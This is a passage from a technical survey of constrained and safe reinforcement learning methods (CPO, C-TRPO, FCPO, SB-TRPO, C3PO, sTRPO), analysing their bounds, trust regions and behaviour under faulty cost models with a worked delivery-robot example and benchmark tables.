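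The costs are far below the limit of 25, at 15.6 or less. Part of the reason may be that SGPC is stricter than the original constraint. It compares the predicted cost of each action with d, whereas the original limit applies to the average. In the robot's problem, the shortcut costs 1, which is over the limit of 0.2. If the search could reach walking from the shortcut, SGPC would always recommend walking, and only a policy that never takes the shortcut, and so earns nothing, would satisfy it. Liu, Zhang and Cong prove that their extra constraint preserves the original optimum only when that optimum already satisfies the constraint, which it does not do here.

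The method is also more sensitive to its settings than the paper's summary suggests. The mean cost for SAC on Hopper was 4.0 when the search considered 16 options, 41.9 with 64 and 1.0 with 1,024. In the ablation study, removing the pull towards the suggested action raised the cost in all six combinations of algorithm and task, which supports the central idea. But no variant removed the recentring, so its contribution to these results is unknown.

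## Constrained policy optimization with trust regions

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), introduced by Achiam and colleagues, predicts the cost of the next policy before the agent adopts it, whereas a multiplier responds to violations after they happen. CPO chooses the policy with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost is within the limit. The predictions come from data on the current policy, so they are reliable only for policies that behave much like it. CPO therefore restricts each update to a trust region, the set of policies within a fixed distance of the current one.

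### Predicting the cost of the next policy

The performance-difference identity depends on the states that the new policy π would visit. CPO replaces them with the states that the current policy π_k visited, which gives an approximate prediction of cost called a surrogate. The agent can calculate the surrogate without running π by weighting each recorded action by π(a|s)/π_k(a|s). The surrogate's value and slope are both correct when the two policies are the same, so a small change of policy causes only a very small error. The error arises because the surrogate ignores changes in which states the agent visits. For example, a robot that turns left more often spends more time in places that the old data barely cover.

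CPO measures the distance between policies by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

E[ Σₐ π(a|s) log( π(a|s) / π_k(a|s) ) ] ≤ δ,

averaged over the states that π_k visits. The divergence is zero for identical policies. Achiam and colleagues set δ to 0.01. By a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, an update can then shift at most √(δ/2), or about 0.07, of the probability from some actions to others, on average across states.

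### Solving for the update

A neural network may have thousands of parameters, so CPO simplifies the problem further. Let x be the change in the parameters, g the gradient of reward, b the gradient of cost, and c = J_C(π_k) − d the current excess over the limit. The problem becomes

maximise gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ,

where the matrix H describes how quickly the KL divergence grows in each direction. The excess c depends on the feasibility estimate, and b is the direction estimate.

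Geometrically, the trust region is an ellipsoid around the current policy and the cost limit is a flat plane. CPO compares c²/(bᵀH⁻¹b), the squared distance to the plane, with 2δ. If the plane is out of reach and the policy is under the limit, every policy in the region has an acceptable predicted cost, and CPO takes an ordinary reward step. If the plane cuts through the region, the solution has the form

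x = κ H⁻¹(g − λb),

where κ scales the step to fit the region. Here λ is a price on cost, as in the Lagrangian method, but CPO calculates it afresh at every update, so it has no accumulated value to lag behind the cost. With one constraint, λ and κ have a closed-form solution. The expensive part is H⁻¹, which CPO approximates with the conjugate gradient method.

A step computed from the linear approximation may still violate the surrogate constraint or leave the trust region, so a backtracking line search shortens it until it satisfies both limits on the recorded data. The line search corrects errors from the linear approximation but not errors in the cost advantages, because it checks the step using the same advantages and does not run the new policy.

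The remaining case is a policy so far over the limit that the plane is out of reach. CPO then ignores reward and takes a recovery step:

x = −√( 2δ / (bᵀH⁻¹b) ) H⁻¹b.

The square root scales the proposed step to reach the edge of the trust region, however small b is. A weak cost gradient that is mostly noise can therefore produce a full-sized step in an almost arbitrary direction. The method of Milosevic, Müller and Scherf is designed to avoid violations earlier, by reshaping the trust region to contain only policies estimated to be safe.

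Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on simulated robots that ran in a circle without leaving a safe zone, or collected apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit. A multiplier method with the same trust-region steps often corrected too much or too little. In one task, the multiplier method's cost spiked around iteration 350, when a four-legged robot learned to run, because the multiplier rose too slowly.

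### What the worst-case bound is worth

CPO comes with a bound on how far an update can exceed the limit. The bound accounts for the change in the states that the agent visits. Suppose an update shifts an average probability D between actions. The discounted shares of time spent in each state then change by at most 2γD/(1−γ) in total, because one different action can alter every later state. Let ε be the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. Averaging over the wrong states then distorts the average cost advantage by at most 2γDε/(1−γ). The surrogate divides that average by 1−γ, and D is at most √(δ/2), so

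J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)².

The squared factor makes the bound very loose for typical discount factors. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the numerator is 0.014 and the denominator 0.0001, so the permitted excess is about 140. But if each step costs between 0 and 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1−γ) = 100, so every policy satisfies the guarantee. Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 in their experiments, which makes the excess about 563 for the same ε, compared with a largest possible total of 200.

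A smaller trust region would help in principle, but to bring the excess down to 1 in the first example, δ would have to be about 0.0000005, roughly 20,000 times smaller than the usual setting. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that penalises distance from the current policy and never breaks the limit when computed with exact quantities. They don't use it because its steps would be too small when γ is close to 1.

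In practice, CPO stays near its limit and doesn't normally exceed it by anything like 140. The worst case requires the agent to move into exactly the states where the surrogate is least accurate. But the bound can't explain why CPO does better than this, so the evidence for its safety comes from experiments. The bound also applies only when the update has a feasible solution, so it doesn't cover recovery steps.

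Achiam and colleagues add a safety margin to the constraint by increasing each step's cost by the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, usually 20. In their ablation, this margin almost completely offset CPO's approximation errors. The predictor is a learned model and may be wrong. A bad prediction can reduce reward unnecessarily or provide too little margin, but it can't make the constraint weaker than the original, because the predictor's output is never negative.

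### Errors in the cost advantages

The bound assumes the agent knows the cost advantages exactly. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which extends CPO to constraints that account for the spread of costs, notes that both its bound and CPO's leave out errors in the estimated advantages and expected costs.

These errors are easy to add. Suppose the estimated total cost of the current policy may be up to b₀ too low, and each estimated cost advantage up to η too low. An update that satisfies the estimated constraint may then exceed the true one by b₀ + η/(1−γ), so the full bound is

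J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + b₀ + η/(1−γ) + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.05 in every advantage can add as much as 5 to the cost. A smaller trust region shrinks the last term but not the η term.

However, the η term is often too pessimistic. True cost advantages average to zero in each state under the current policy. If the estimated ones do too, their errors cancel for the current policy and matter only insofar as the new policy takes different actions. The extra cost is then at most η√(2δ)/(1−γ), which is 0.7 in this example instead of 5. A trust region can therefore limit the harm from these errors in a single update, but the harm can still accumulate over many updates unless the agent also measures the resulting cost.

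Overestimating the size of the cost gradient can also be harmful. Achiam and colleagues estimated advantages by blending observed costs with critic predictions. For their more complex robots, the setting that relied most on observed costs greatly overestimated the gradient's size, and CPO took unsafe steps. This is possibly because an overestimated gradient makes a small correction look sufficient when the policy is over the limit.

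Other work tries to correct the advantages directly. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026), for instance, keeps CPO's update but adds a cost based on a memory of unsafe states.

### The robot with limited steps

The delivery robot's episode ends after one decision, so a new policy can't change which states it visits. The surrogate would therefore be exact with correct costs, and any violation comes from the cost model alone. Suppose the robot never runs and starts with a shortcut probability of 0.05. Each update may change that probability by at most 0.07, the largest change that a KL limit of 0.01 could allow. The limit allows smaller changes when a probability is close to 0 or 1, so real training would take at least as many steps.

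The true cost equals the shortcut probability. With correct costs, this probability rises from 0.05 to 0.12, then 0.19, and stops at 0.20. The next table shows the results for the faulty models.

| Cost model | Feasibility from the model | Feasibility measured |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.12, 0.19, 0.26, 0.33, 0.40, then stays | 0.12, 0.19, 0.21, 0.19, 0.21, and so on |
| C | 0.12, 0.19, 0.26, and so on up to 1.0 | 0.12, 0.19, 0.26, then no usable direction |

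If Model A supplies both estimates, the robot stops at a modelled cost of 0.2, which is a true cost of 0.4. The trust region makes it take at least five steps to get there, but the final policy is as unsafe as with a multiplier.

Measuring the true cost helps, but the correction is imperfect. At a shortcut probability of 0.19, the robot has 0.01 of its budget left. Model A underestimates the cost of the shortcut by half, so the robot calculates that it can raise the probability by 0.02, to 0.21. It is then 0.01 over budget, calculates that it must lower the probability by 0.02, and returns to 0.19. The average cost equals the limit, but half of the policies slightly exceed it.

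More generally, if the model multiplies every cost by k, each unrestricted update multiplies the distance from the limit by 1 − 1/k. Model A has k = 0.5, so the factor is −1 and the swings stay the same size. With k = 0.8 the swings shrink quickly. With k = 0.25 they grow until the cap on step size prevents further growth, and the robot then alternates between 0.16 and 0.23. With k = 2 a robot that starts over the limit halves its excess at each update but never quite removes it.

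CPO uses the predicted size of each change directly, so a scale error remains in every update, though the trust region limits the damage. In the multiplier method, by contrast, the multiplier can compensate for a scale error in the direction estimate by settling at a different value.

If Model C supplies both estimates, the robot crosses the limit on its third update and takes at least 14 updates to reach the point where it always takes the shortcut. Measured costs reveal the violation at 0.26, but the model's cost gradient is zero, so the recovery formula divides zero by zero. With a neural network, the gradient would consist of the critic's errors. The trust region does not prevent the damage from an omitted cost, but it delays the damage, which may give someone time to notice.

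### Costs over a finite episode

CPO's estimate of how an update will affect cost can be wrong even with an accurate critic if the critic predicts discounted cost over an infinite horizon but the limit, as in many benchmarks, applies to the undiscounted cost of a fixed-length episode. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* that this mismatch can make the estimate useless.

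One problem is that discounting gives later costs less weight. With γ = 0.99, a cost on the last step of a 100-step episode counts for only 37% as much as the same cost on the first, although the benchmark counts both in full. Another problem is that the remaining cost depends on the time left. A robot near a hazard has much less opportunity to incur costs with five steps left than with 95, but a critic given only the robot's position can't distinguish these cases.

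Dai and colleagues illustrate the failure with an agent that moves along a line. Each position has a known cost, and the total over 100 steps must stay below 8. After each small update, they divide the error in the predicted cost change by the size of the actual change. Predicting no change would score 1. The advantage-based estimate sometimes scored above 1, making it less accurate than assuming the update had no effect.

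Their alternative requires a differentiable simulator, one through which a program can trace how a small change in the policy's parameters alters every later state and cost. This gives the gradient of the undiscounted total over the finite episode. The estimate for a parameter change x is then

J_C(θ + x) ≈ J_C(θ) + xᵀ∇J_C(θ).

The error is at most half the squared length of x times the largest curvature of J_C along x. The resulting algorithm, Constrained Gradient-based Policy Optimization (CGPO), solves much the same problem as CPO but uses this estimate and limits the length of x. Its worst-case bound has no factor of 1/(1−γ)², but it depends on the curvature, which is hard to calculate and may itself grow with episode length.

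After each update, CGPO compares the predicted reward and cost with the actual ones and adjusts the trust region accordingly. It shrinks the region if the reward prediction was poor or if the cost error was large relative to the remaining distance from the cost limit. CPO's line search does not compare its predictions with the new policy's actual behaviour.

The improvement seems to come only partly from using the right horizon. Dai and colleagues also tried a gradient that uses the undiscounted episode total but relies on random sampling instead of differentiating through the simulator. In one set of updates, its relative error was 0.34 for one-step episodes and 65 for 200-step episodes, while the differentiable version's error stayed below 0.01. This suggests that sampling noise matters at least as much as discounting in long episodes, and that an undiscounted critic alone would not solve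 the problem.

In tests on four simulated robots, CGPO violated the limit less often than CPO in the comparisons where both reached the critical region. For a four-legged robot, CGPO violated it in 6% of updates near the limit, compared with 25% for CPO. But few real environments are differentiable. Dai and colleagues show that a learned model can supply the gradients instead, which makes the method vulnerable to errors in that model. Their tasks limit smooth quantities such as speed and distance. By contrast, a cost that is 1 in a collision and 0 otherwise has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so this kind of differentiation would treat it much as Model C treats the shortcut.

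### Requiring a share of the possible cost reduction

CPO's recovery step may also leave the agent with a safe but useless policy. In *SB-TRPO*, Kanwar, Wagner and Ong (2026) consider tasks where the cost limit is zero because any violation would be catastrophic. Until a policy is perfectly safe, it is over the limit, so CPO may spend most of its training on recovery steps that ignore reward.

In their example decision process, taking action a in the starting state leads to a second state that gives a reward, but taking a again there leads to a violation. The best policy takes a only at the start, which is safe and earns γ. The expected cost depends on the product of the probabilities of taking a in the two states, so a recovery step can reduce it by lowering either one. CPO also lowers the probability at the start, or at best leaves it unchanged, even though the policy must take a there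 to earn the reward.

Kanwar and colleagues prove that CPO never leaves recovery. The KL limit prevents any probability from reaching exactly zero, so the cost never reaches zero. The reward never exceeds γ times the initial probability of taking action a at the start. If that probability is 0.1 and γ is 0.99, CPO earns at most 0.099, although 0.99 is available.

The proof depends on the cost limit being exactly zero, since CPO would leave recovery once the cost fell below any positive limit. It also depends on the order of the policies in the KL divergence, which is the reverse of the order Achiam and colleagues use. In their order, an update can set a small probability to exactly zero, after which the robot could safely seek the reward. The trap is still plausible in practice, though, because the usual neural-network policies never assign an action exactly zero probability.

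Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimization (SB-TRPO) avoids a separate recovery phase. At each update, it calculates the largest cost reduction possible within the trust region and requires the new policy to achieve a fixed fraction β of that reduction. The rest of the update can improve reward. In the paper's zero-cost setting, β = 1 reproduces CPO. The experiments mainly use β = 0.75.

In practice, the algorithm calculates the step that is best for reward, Δ_r, and the step that is best for cost, Δ_c, and mixes them:

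Δ = (1 − μ)Δ_r + μΔ_c.

It chooses the smallest μ that achieves the required reduction. Suppose the reward step would raise cost by 1 and the cost step would lower it by 2. With β = 0.75, the mixture must lower cost by 1.5, which requires μ = 5/6. If the reward step alone lowers cost enough, μ is zero.

Kanwar and colleagues prove that, for finite decision processes and exact updates, cost converges to the lowest achievable level for any β above 0. If β is also below 1, reward converges to the best level available at that cost. For the practical algorithm, they prove only that a sufficiently small step with exact gradients lowers the cost, and that it does not lower the reward if the cost step doesn't conflict with the reward gradient.

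The experiments support the proposed explanation for CPO's caution. On a task where a simulated car drives in a circle, CPO's updates were mostly at right angles to the reward gradient or pointed away from it. SB-TRPO's updates were mostly 60 to 70 degrees from the gradient, so they improved reward. Both methods completed about 99% of episodes without a violation, but SB-TRPO earned far more reward.

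SB-TRPO also responds differently to a faulty cost estimate. If every modelled cost is half its true size, the required and predicted reductions both halve and μ stays the same, so a uniform scale error in the gradient has no effect. An error in the feasibility estimate has no effect either, because the update never compares an estimated total with a limit. However, SB-TRPO can't aim for a positive limit. With Models A and B, the delivery robot would eventually always walk, which is safe but earns nothing, even though the limit allows some use of the shortcut. With Model C, it would always take the shortcut.

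In one ablation, Kanwar and colleagues compared a version with a learned critic to one that used only observed returns. After a small adjustment of β, the two achieved similar safety and reward, so critic bias may not have been the main difficulty in these tasks. Kanwar and colleagues suggest that rare cost signals and noisy gradients explain part of the remaining violations.

### Making every policy a valid starting point

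Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, remove the recovery phase in another way. Their method, FCPO, allows an update to exceed the limit but charges a penalty for the predicted excess:

maximise (predicted reward) − σ max(0, predicted cost − d), within a KL trust region.

Optimization can now start from any policy, including one far over the limit. The penalty is called exact because the penalised problem has the same solution as the constrained one if σ is large enough; σ must be at least as large as the optimal Lagrange multiplier. An ordinary quadratic penalty usually leaves a small violation at any finite strength, because it is almost flat near the limit.

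The penalty has a sharp corner at the limit, which makes it awkward to optimise directly. FCPO introduces a slack variable ξ, equal to the limit minus the predicted cost, and uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). This algorithm splits the problem into three steps that it repeats in turn:

1. Improve the policy while holding the slack and the multiplier fixed.
2. Update the slack, balancing the penalty for a violation against agreement with the predicted cost.
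3. Adjust the multiplier according to the remaining disagreement between the slack and the predicted cost.

Sun and colleagues point out that the resulting penalty weight on cost combines accumulated errors, the current error and the predicted change, much like PID control. Their practical version replaces CPO's matrix calculations with PPO's clipped updates and stops an update early if the KL divergence becomes too large.

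With a large enough σ, the size of the violation provably never increases, and a policy within the limit stays within it. The proof covers a version with extra penalties for the worst-case effect of changing the policy. As with CPO, those penalties would make the steps tiny, so the practical method replaces them with a trust region. The practical method's bound is CPO's bound plus any remaining predicted excess, and it is just as loose when γ is close to 1. In final tests, FCPO met the cost limit on six of eight tasks.

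A scale error can make the exact penalty too weak to enforce the constraint. The delivery robot's optimal multiplier is 2, so with correct costs σ = 3 is enough to stop it at a shortcut probability of 0.2. Under Model A the optimal multiplier is 4. Each unit of shortcut probability above the apparent limit earns a reward of 2 but incurs a penalty of only 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, so the robot increases that probability until it always takes the shortcut. Measuring the current cost does not help, because the penalty for each further increase is still too small. The multiplier in FCPO can't compensate either, since the exact version of the slack update keeps it between zero and σ.

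A larger σ prevents this failure. Sun and colleagues tried values of 5, 10, 20 and 40 and found little difference in reward or cost, as the theory predicts when all four exceed the optimal multiplier. With σ = 5, the robot under Model A would stop at a true cost of 0.4 if the model supplied the feasibility estimate, as it does with CPO. No value of σ helps with Model C, because the predicted cost of the shortcut is zero.

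## Trust regions that contain only policies estimated to be safe

In CPO, the cost limit has no effect until an update would reach it, so the policy may move directly toward the limit and then overshoot. Constrained Trust Region Policy Optimization (C-TRPO), by Milosevic and colleagues, builds the limit into the measure of distance between policies. The distance to another policy grows without bound as that policy's cost approaches the limit, so a trust region of any finite size contains only policies with costs below the limit.

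### A distance that grows near the limit

The KL divergence belongs to a family called Bregman divergences. Each one comes from a convex function F and measures the gap between F at one point and the tangent to F drawn at another:

D(x‖y) = F(x) − F(y) − ∇F(y)ᵀ(x − y).

For the usual trust region, the points are occupancy measures and F is Σ q(s,a) log π(a|s), the negative entropy of the policy's choices. C-TRPO adds a barrier term:

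F(q) = Σ q(s,a) log π(a|s) + β φ(m), with m = d − J_C(π).

The margin m is the part of the cost limit that the policy leaves unused, and β sets the strength of the barrier. The function φ is convex and becomes infinitely steep as m falls to zero. Milosevic and colleagues suggest −log m or m log m for φ.

With −log m, the barrier adds the following to the distance from the current policy, with margin m_k, to a new policy with margin m:

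β ( m_k/m − 1 − log(m_k/m) ).

Halving the margin adds 0.31β, while cutting it to a tenth adds 6.7β and to a hundredth 94β.

The paper states the steepness condition with the wrong sign. It requires the slope of φ to tend to plus infinity as the margin m falls to zero, but for both suggested barriers the slope tends to minus infinity. No convex function could meet the condition as written, because the slope of a convex function never decreases as m increases. The proofs still hold because they only require the magnitude of the slope to tend to infinity.

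### From the exact distance to an algorithm

The exact distance depends on the cost of the new policy, which the agent doesn't know before running it. C-TRPO therefore uses the same prediction as CPO, based on cost advantages from the current policy's data. If m is now the estimated margin of the current policy and Δ the predicted rise in cost, the barrier part of the distance becomes

φ(m − Δ) − φ(m) + φ′(m)Δ.

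The update maximises predicted reward while keeping the average KL divergence plus β times this term below δ. A policy whose predicted cost exceeds the limit counts as infinitely far away. The feasibility estimate determines m, and the direction estimate determines Δ.

The surrogate also uses the tangent at the current policy instead of the new one, which matters for m log m, the barrier in the paper's experiments. The barrier part of the surrogate then reaches only βm at the limit, although its slope there is still infinite. Once βm is below δ, the barrier alone may not keep the trust region away from the limit, and the algorithm relies on its explicit rule against predicted costs over the limit. With −log m, the surrogate still grows without bound as the policy approaches the limit.

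As in CPO, the algorithm approximates the region by an ellipsoid. In the notation used for CPO, where x is the parameter change, g the reward gradient and b the cost gradient, the constraint is

½ xᵀ( H + β φ″(m) b bᵀ )x ≤ δ.

The curvature φ″(m) is 1/m for m log m and 1/m² for −log m. The extra term flattens the ellipsoid in the direction that changes cost, and flattens it more as the margin shrinks. The resulting step is proportional to H⁻¹(g − λb), where

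λ = β φ″(m) bᵀH⁻¹g / ( 1 + β φ″(m) bᵀH⁻¹b ).

So C-TRPO also penalizes cost, with a weight that depends on the margin. The weight can be close to zero far from the limit. As the policy gets very near the limit, the weight approaches the value at which the step leaves predicted cost unchanged, and the policy then moves parallel to the limit. A line search shortens any step that leaves the trust region.

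C-TRPO's policy can still exceed the limit, because the algorithm's estimates are imperfect or because the initial policy was already over it. The barrier is undefined outside the limit, so the algorithm switches to a recovery step like CPO's. Milosevic and colleagues found that a policy that starts over the limit can get stuck at the boundary. This is probably because the flattened ellipsoid restricts changes that lower cost as much as changes that raise it. They therefore use hysteresis, continuing recovery until the estimated cost falls to a stricter threshold. Their experiments set this threshold at 80% of the limit, so with a limit of 25, the estimated cost must fall to 20 before the algorithm optimizes reward again.

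This design needs a positive limit. If the limit is zero, as in the tasks that Kanwar and colleagues study, no policy has a positive margin, so the barrier is never defined.

### What the theory guarantees

If the agent could calculate the exact distance and solve each update exactly, a policy that started within the cost limit would stay within it. With infinitely small steps, training follows a continuous path called the constrained natural policy gradient flow. Milosevic and colleagues prove that this path never crosses the cost limit and that its reward converges to the best available within that limit. If several policies within the limit achieve this reward, the path leads to the one closest to the starting policy under the new distance.

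These results assume exact gradients, a parametrisation that can represent every policy, and a finite decision process in which every policy visits every state. In an example with two states and two actions, paths from ten safe starting policies stayed within the limit with both β = 0.01 and β = 1.

The sampled algorithm has no such guarantee. It takes finite steps and estimates the margin and the cost advantages from data, and its surrogate ignores changes in which states the policy visits. The theory suggests it should stay safe if the steps are small enough and the estimates accurate enough, but provides no threshold for either.

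There is a worst-case bound for a single update. It has the same form as CPO's, except that the trust-region size δ in the last term becomes

δ(β) = δ − β × (barrier part of the distance).

The paper describes the bound as higher than CPO's, but the formula implies that it is at least as tight, because the barrier part is never negative and so δ(β) is at most δ. In the earlier example, where CPO's permitted excess was about 140, a step whose barrier part took up three quarters of δ would have a permitted excess of about 70. That is still very loose when no policy can cost more than 100. If a step leaves the predicted cost unchanged, its barrier part is zero and its bound is no better than CPO's.

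### Between CPO and a barrier penalty

As β falls towards zero, C-TRPO's trust region expands to fill the part of CPO's region within the predicted limit, so the update approaches CPO's. This result applies to the surrogate region before the ellipsoid approximation. In the practical algorithm, λ also falls to zero, which leaves a plain reward step that the line search shortens at the limit. CPO would instead turn the step to follow the limit.

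C-TRPO also resembles methods that add a barrier penalty to the reward, but those methods change which policy is best. With the logarithmic penalty of Yang, Wang and colleagues at τ = 10, the delivery robot's policy settles at a cost of 0.15, and further training does not change that.

C-TRPO's barrier measures distance from the current policy. The barrier's slope is zero at that policy, so it restricts the next step without making the current policy preferable to a better one. After each update, the algorithm measures distance from the new policy. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) describes this as a barrier that recedes as the policy advances. The policy at time t on the continuous path maximises reward minus 1/t times the distance from the starting policy, so the barrier's influence disappears as t increases.

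The robot's path is easy to calculate with the −log barrier if β = 1 and we ignore the KL term. From a starting margin of 0.15, the margin at time t is

1 / ( 1/0.15 + 2t ).

It is 0.038 at t = 10 and 0.005 at t = 100, and it approaches zero without becoming negative. A fixed penalty could follow a similar path only if the designer kept increasing τ.

Belouadah and colleagues also note that the penalty method Interior-point Policy Optimization (IPO), which uses a logarithmic barrier, needs a starting policy within the limit and gives suboptimal solutions in practice. They add that Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization (P3O), which uses an exact penalty as FCPO does, needs a large coefficient that can amplify errors in the gradient. C-TRPO avoids both the permanent shift and the large coefficient, but the shape of its trust region depends on the cost estimate.

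### The barrier under the three cost models

A feasibility estimate that is too low shifts the barrier, just as it shifts a multiplier's settling point. With a limit of 25 and an estimate 5 too low, the barrier is at a true cost of 30. The recovery threshold helps only briefly, because recovery ends at an estimated cost of 20, or a true cost of 25, and the policy's true cost can then climb towards 30.

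For the delivery robot, we can use the −log barrier with β = 1 and the KL limit of 0.01 that CPO used. The barrier term then depends only on the fraction of the margin that an update is predicted to use, which can be at most about 13.5%. If the costs are correct and the shortcut probability starts at 0.05, C-TRPO would need at least ten updates to reach 0.165, whereas CPO could reach 0.2 in three. The KL term would slow C-TRPO further.

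When Model A supplies both estimates, the barrier is at a modelled cost of 0.2, which is a true cost of 0.4. The robot's true cost gradually approaches 0.4 and passes the true limit on the way. Model B gives the same result because the robot never runs. Under Model C, the shortcut has no predicted cost, so the barrier has no effect on it and the robot ends up always taking it.

Measuring the true cost helps C-TRPO more than it helped CPO. Under Model A, a C-TRPO update predicted to use 13.5% of the measured margin actually uses 27%, so the robot stays within the limit. CPO alternated between 0.19 and 0.21 because each update was sized to use the whole predicted margin. With the −log barrier, the model would have to understate costs by a factor of more than seven for a single C-TRPO update to cross the limit.

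The m log m barrier gives less protection here because it is weak when the margin is this small. From a measured cost of 0.195, Model A would allow the robot to move to almost 0.205. This is only slightly over the limit, but it would trigger recovery until the measured cost fell to 0.16.

Measurement doesn't solve the problem with Model C, because recovery has no cost gradient to follow, as with CPO.

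### Noise near the limit

The barrier is most sensitive to errors where the margin is small. Suppose the limit is 25 and the cost estimate may be wrong by 2 in either direction. The next table gives the range of estimated curvature φ″ at two true costs.

| True cost | True margin | Curvature with m log m | Curvature with −log m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 | 0.083 to 0.125 | 0.007 to 0.016 |
| 22.5 | 2.5 | 0.22 to 2 | 0.05 to 4 |

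At a cost of 15, the same error changes the curvature of m log m by a factor of 1.5. At a cost of 22.5, it changes that curvature by a factor of nine and the curvature of −log by a factor of 81. At that cost, an error slightly above 2.5 could also put the estimate over the limit and start an unnecessary recovery. The curvature also multiplies b bᵀ, so a noisy cost gradient can flatten the trust region in the wrong direction, and this effect is strongest near the limit.

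Milosevic and colleagues tested sensitivity to noise on AntVelocity, a task where a simulated four-legged robot earns reward for distance and incurs cost for excessive speed. They trained several policies and added white noise of different standard deviations to the cost value estimates. They measured safety by cost regret, the total amount by which expected cost exceeds the limit over all training iterations. Iterations with costs below the limit do not reduce this total. Cost regret increased with the amount of noise, while final reward fell slightly at a standard deviation of 0.5.

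This is some evidence that C-TRPO degrades gradually under random error, but the test covers only one task, on which the method does well. Because white noise averages to zero, the test also provides little evidence about a critic that consistently underestimates cost. Such a critic could move the barrier.

### Separating the barrier from the recovery rule

C-TRPO differs from CPO in its distance and its recovery threshold, so Milosevic and colleagues ran each algorithm with and without hysteresis. They used eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, five seeds and 10 million steps per run, with β = 1 and the 80% threshold. Hysteresis improved safety for both algorithms and slightly reduced C-TRPO's reward. C-TRPO without hysteresis still had lower aggregate cost regret than CPO with it, so the new distance accounts for at least part of the improvement.

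The results for individual tasks are less even. The next table compares the full C-TRPO algorithm with CPO at a cost limit of 25.

| Task | CPO cost regret | C-TRPO cost regret | C-TRPO final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,324 | 244 | 18.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,142 | 105 | 20.0 |
| Hopper | 3,568 | 1,056 | 20.4 |
| Humanoid | 117 | 186 | 12.2 |
| RacecarCircle | 2,247 | 1,466 | 21.7 |
| PointPush | 2,701 | 2,626 | 27.1 |
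| PointGoal | 2,532 | 2,460 | 29.6 |
| CarButton | 6,067 | 6,300 | 36.8 |

C-TRPO cut cost regret by about 70% to 90% on Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper. On PointPush, PointGoal and CarButton, it left cost regret almost unchanged, and the final policy exceeded the cost limit. Milosevic and colleagues say the method's performance depends closely on accurate estimates of cost values and advantages. These may be harder to estimate in navigation tasks, where cost depends on entering particular unsafe areas. A policy that spends much of its training in recovery would also benefit little from a barrier that works only within the limit.

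Belouadah and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ran C-TRPO on nine tasks. C-TRPO finished within the limit on all five running and swimming tasks but exceeded it on three of the four navigation tasks, with a cost of 34.8 on CarButton. A "safe trust region" is therefore only estimated to be safe, and on some tasks the estimate is poor enough that the final policy is unsafe.

Milosevic and colleagues also varied β and the recovery threshold separately on AntVelocity. Raising β made C-TRPO enforce the limit more strictly, and reward fell only when β exceeded 1. They attribute this drop partly to the barrier term being noisier than the KL term. Setting the recovery threshold below the limit also seemed to help, perhaps because the distance estimates are more reliable when the policy has some margin.

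The recommended β = 1 may not transfer to other problems. If a change of units multiplies both the costs and the limit by a hundred, the m log m barrier becomes a hundred times stronger. A designer who switches from average cost per step to total cost per episode would therefore need to adjust β. The −log barrier doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on the fraction of the margin used, but the paper uses m log m because it performed better in experiments.

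### A receding barrier without a recovery step

The follow-up method, Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization (C3PO), replaces the barrier with a penalty defined on both sides of the limit. Milosevic and colleagues show that, for updates that raise predicted cost, limiting the −log barrier is equivalent to letting an update use at most a fraction w of the margin m. C3PO therefore penalises any predicted rise in cost above wm. If the policy is already over the limit, C3PO penalises the predicted excess, as FCPO does. This removes the need for a separate recovery phase and allows the use of PPO's updates, which take less computation.

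The experiments set w to 0.05 and the penalty coefficient to 30. The delivery robot's optimal multiplier is 2, so the cost model would have to understate costs by a factor of about 15 before this penalty became too weak to stop the robot. The penalty would still not apply to costs that the model omits.

C3PO finished within the cost limit of 25 on six of eight tasks, with costs between 1.2 and 15 on the four running tasks. But on PointGoal and CarButton, its final costs were 37.9 and 53.4, compared with 23.3 and 34.0 for C-TRPO in the same study. It earned more reward than C-TRPO on both tasks, 23.8 against 19.3 on PointGoal, but by exceeding the limit.

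## Excluding policies and actions identified as unsafe

The trust region of Milosevic and colleagues excludes policies whose estimated total cost is too high. Other methods identify dangerous behaviour and keep the agent away from it. They can limit how closely the agent's policy resembles a dangerous one, override risky actions as the agent runs, or confine the policy's parameters to a region verified in advance. Each method needs different information about cost, so the same error in the cost model can do much more damage to one than to another.

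### Learning a policy to avoid

In *SAAC*, Flet-Berliac and Basu (2022) train an adversary that tries to break the safety constraint together with an agent that maximises its return given what the adversary does. The constraint enters the agent's objective only as a repulsion term that pushes the two policies apart. *Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning* introduces AdvEx-RL, which first trains an adversary to cause as many violations as possible, then trains a safety policy to differ from the adversary as much as possible. The safety policy doesn't depend on the task, so the paper describes it as a "safety firewall" for other agents.

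*Safe, Trust Region Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (NeurIPS 2025 workshop) applies this idea to the trust-region update. Its method, sTRPO, trains an auxiliary unsafe policy to represent high-risk behaviour. Each update reduces the task policy's overlap with the unsafe policy while staying close to the current policy. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can train the unsafe policy in simulation, so a real robot never has to behave dangerously to provide examples. *OSIL* (2026) instead uses unsafe experience to infer costs from trajectories marked as non-preferred.

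sTRPO guides its updates with a "joint advantage" that covers both return and safety. It uses generalized advantage estimation (GAE), a standard technique that adds up a critic's prediction errors along a run. For cost, the estimate is

δ_t + γκ δ_{t+1} + (γκ)² δ_{t+2} + …, where δ_t = c_t + γV_C(s_{t+1}) − V_C(s_t).

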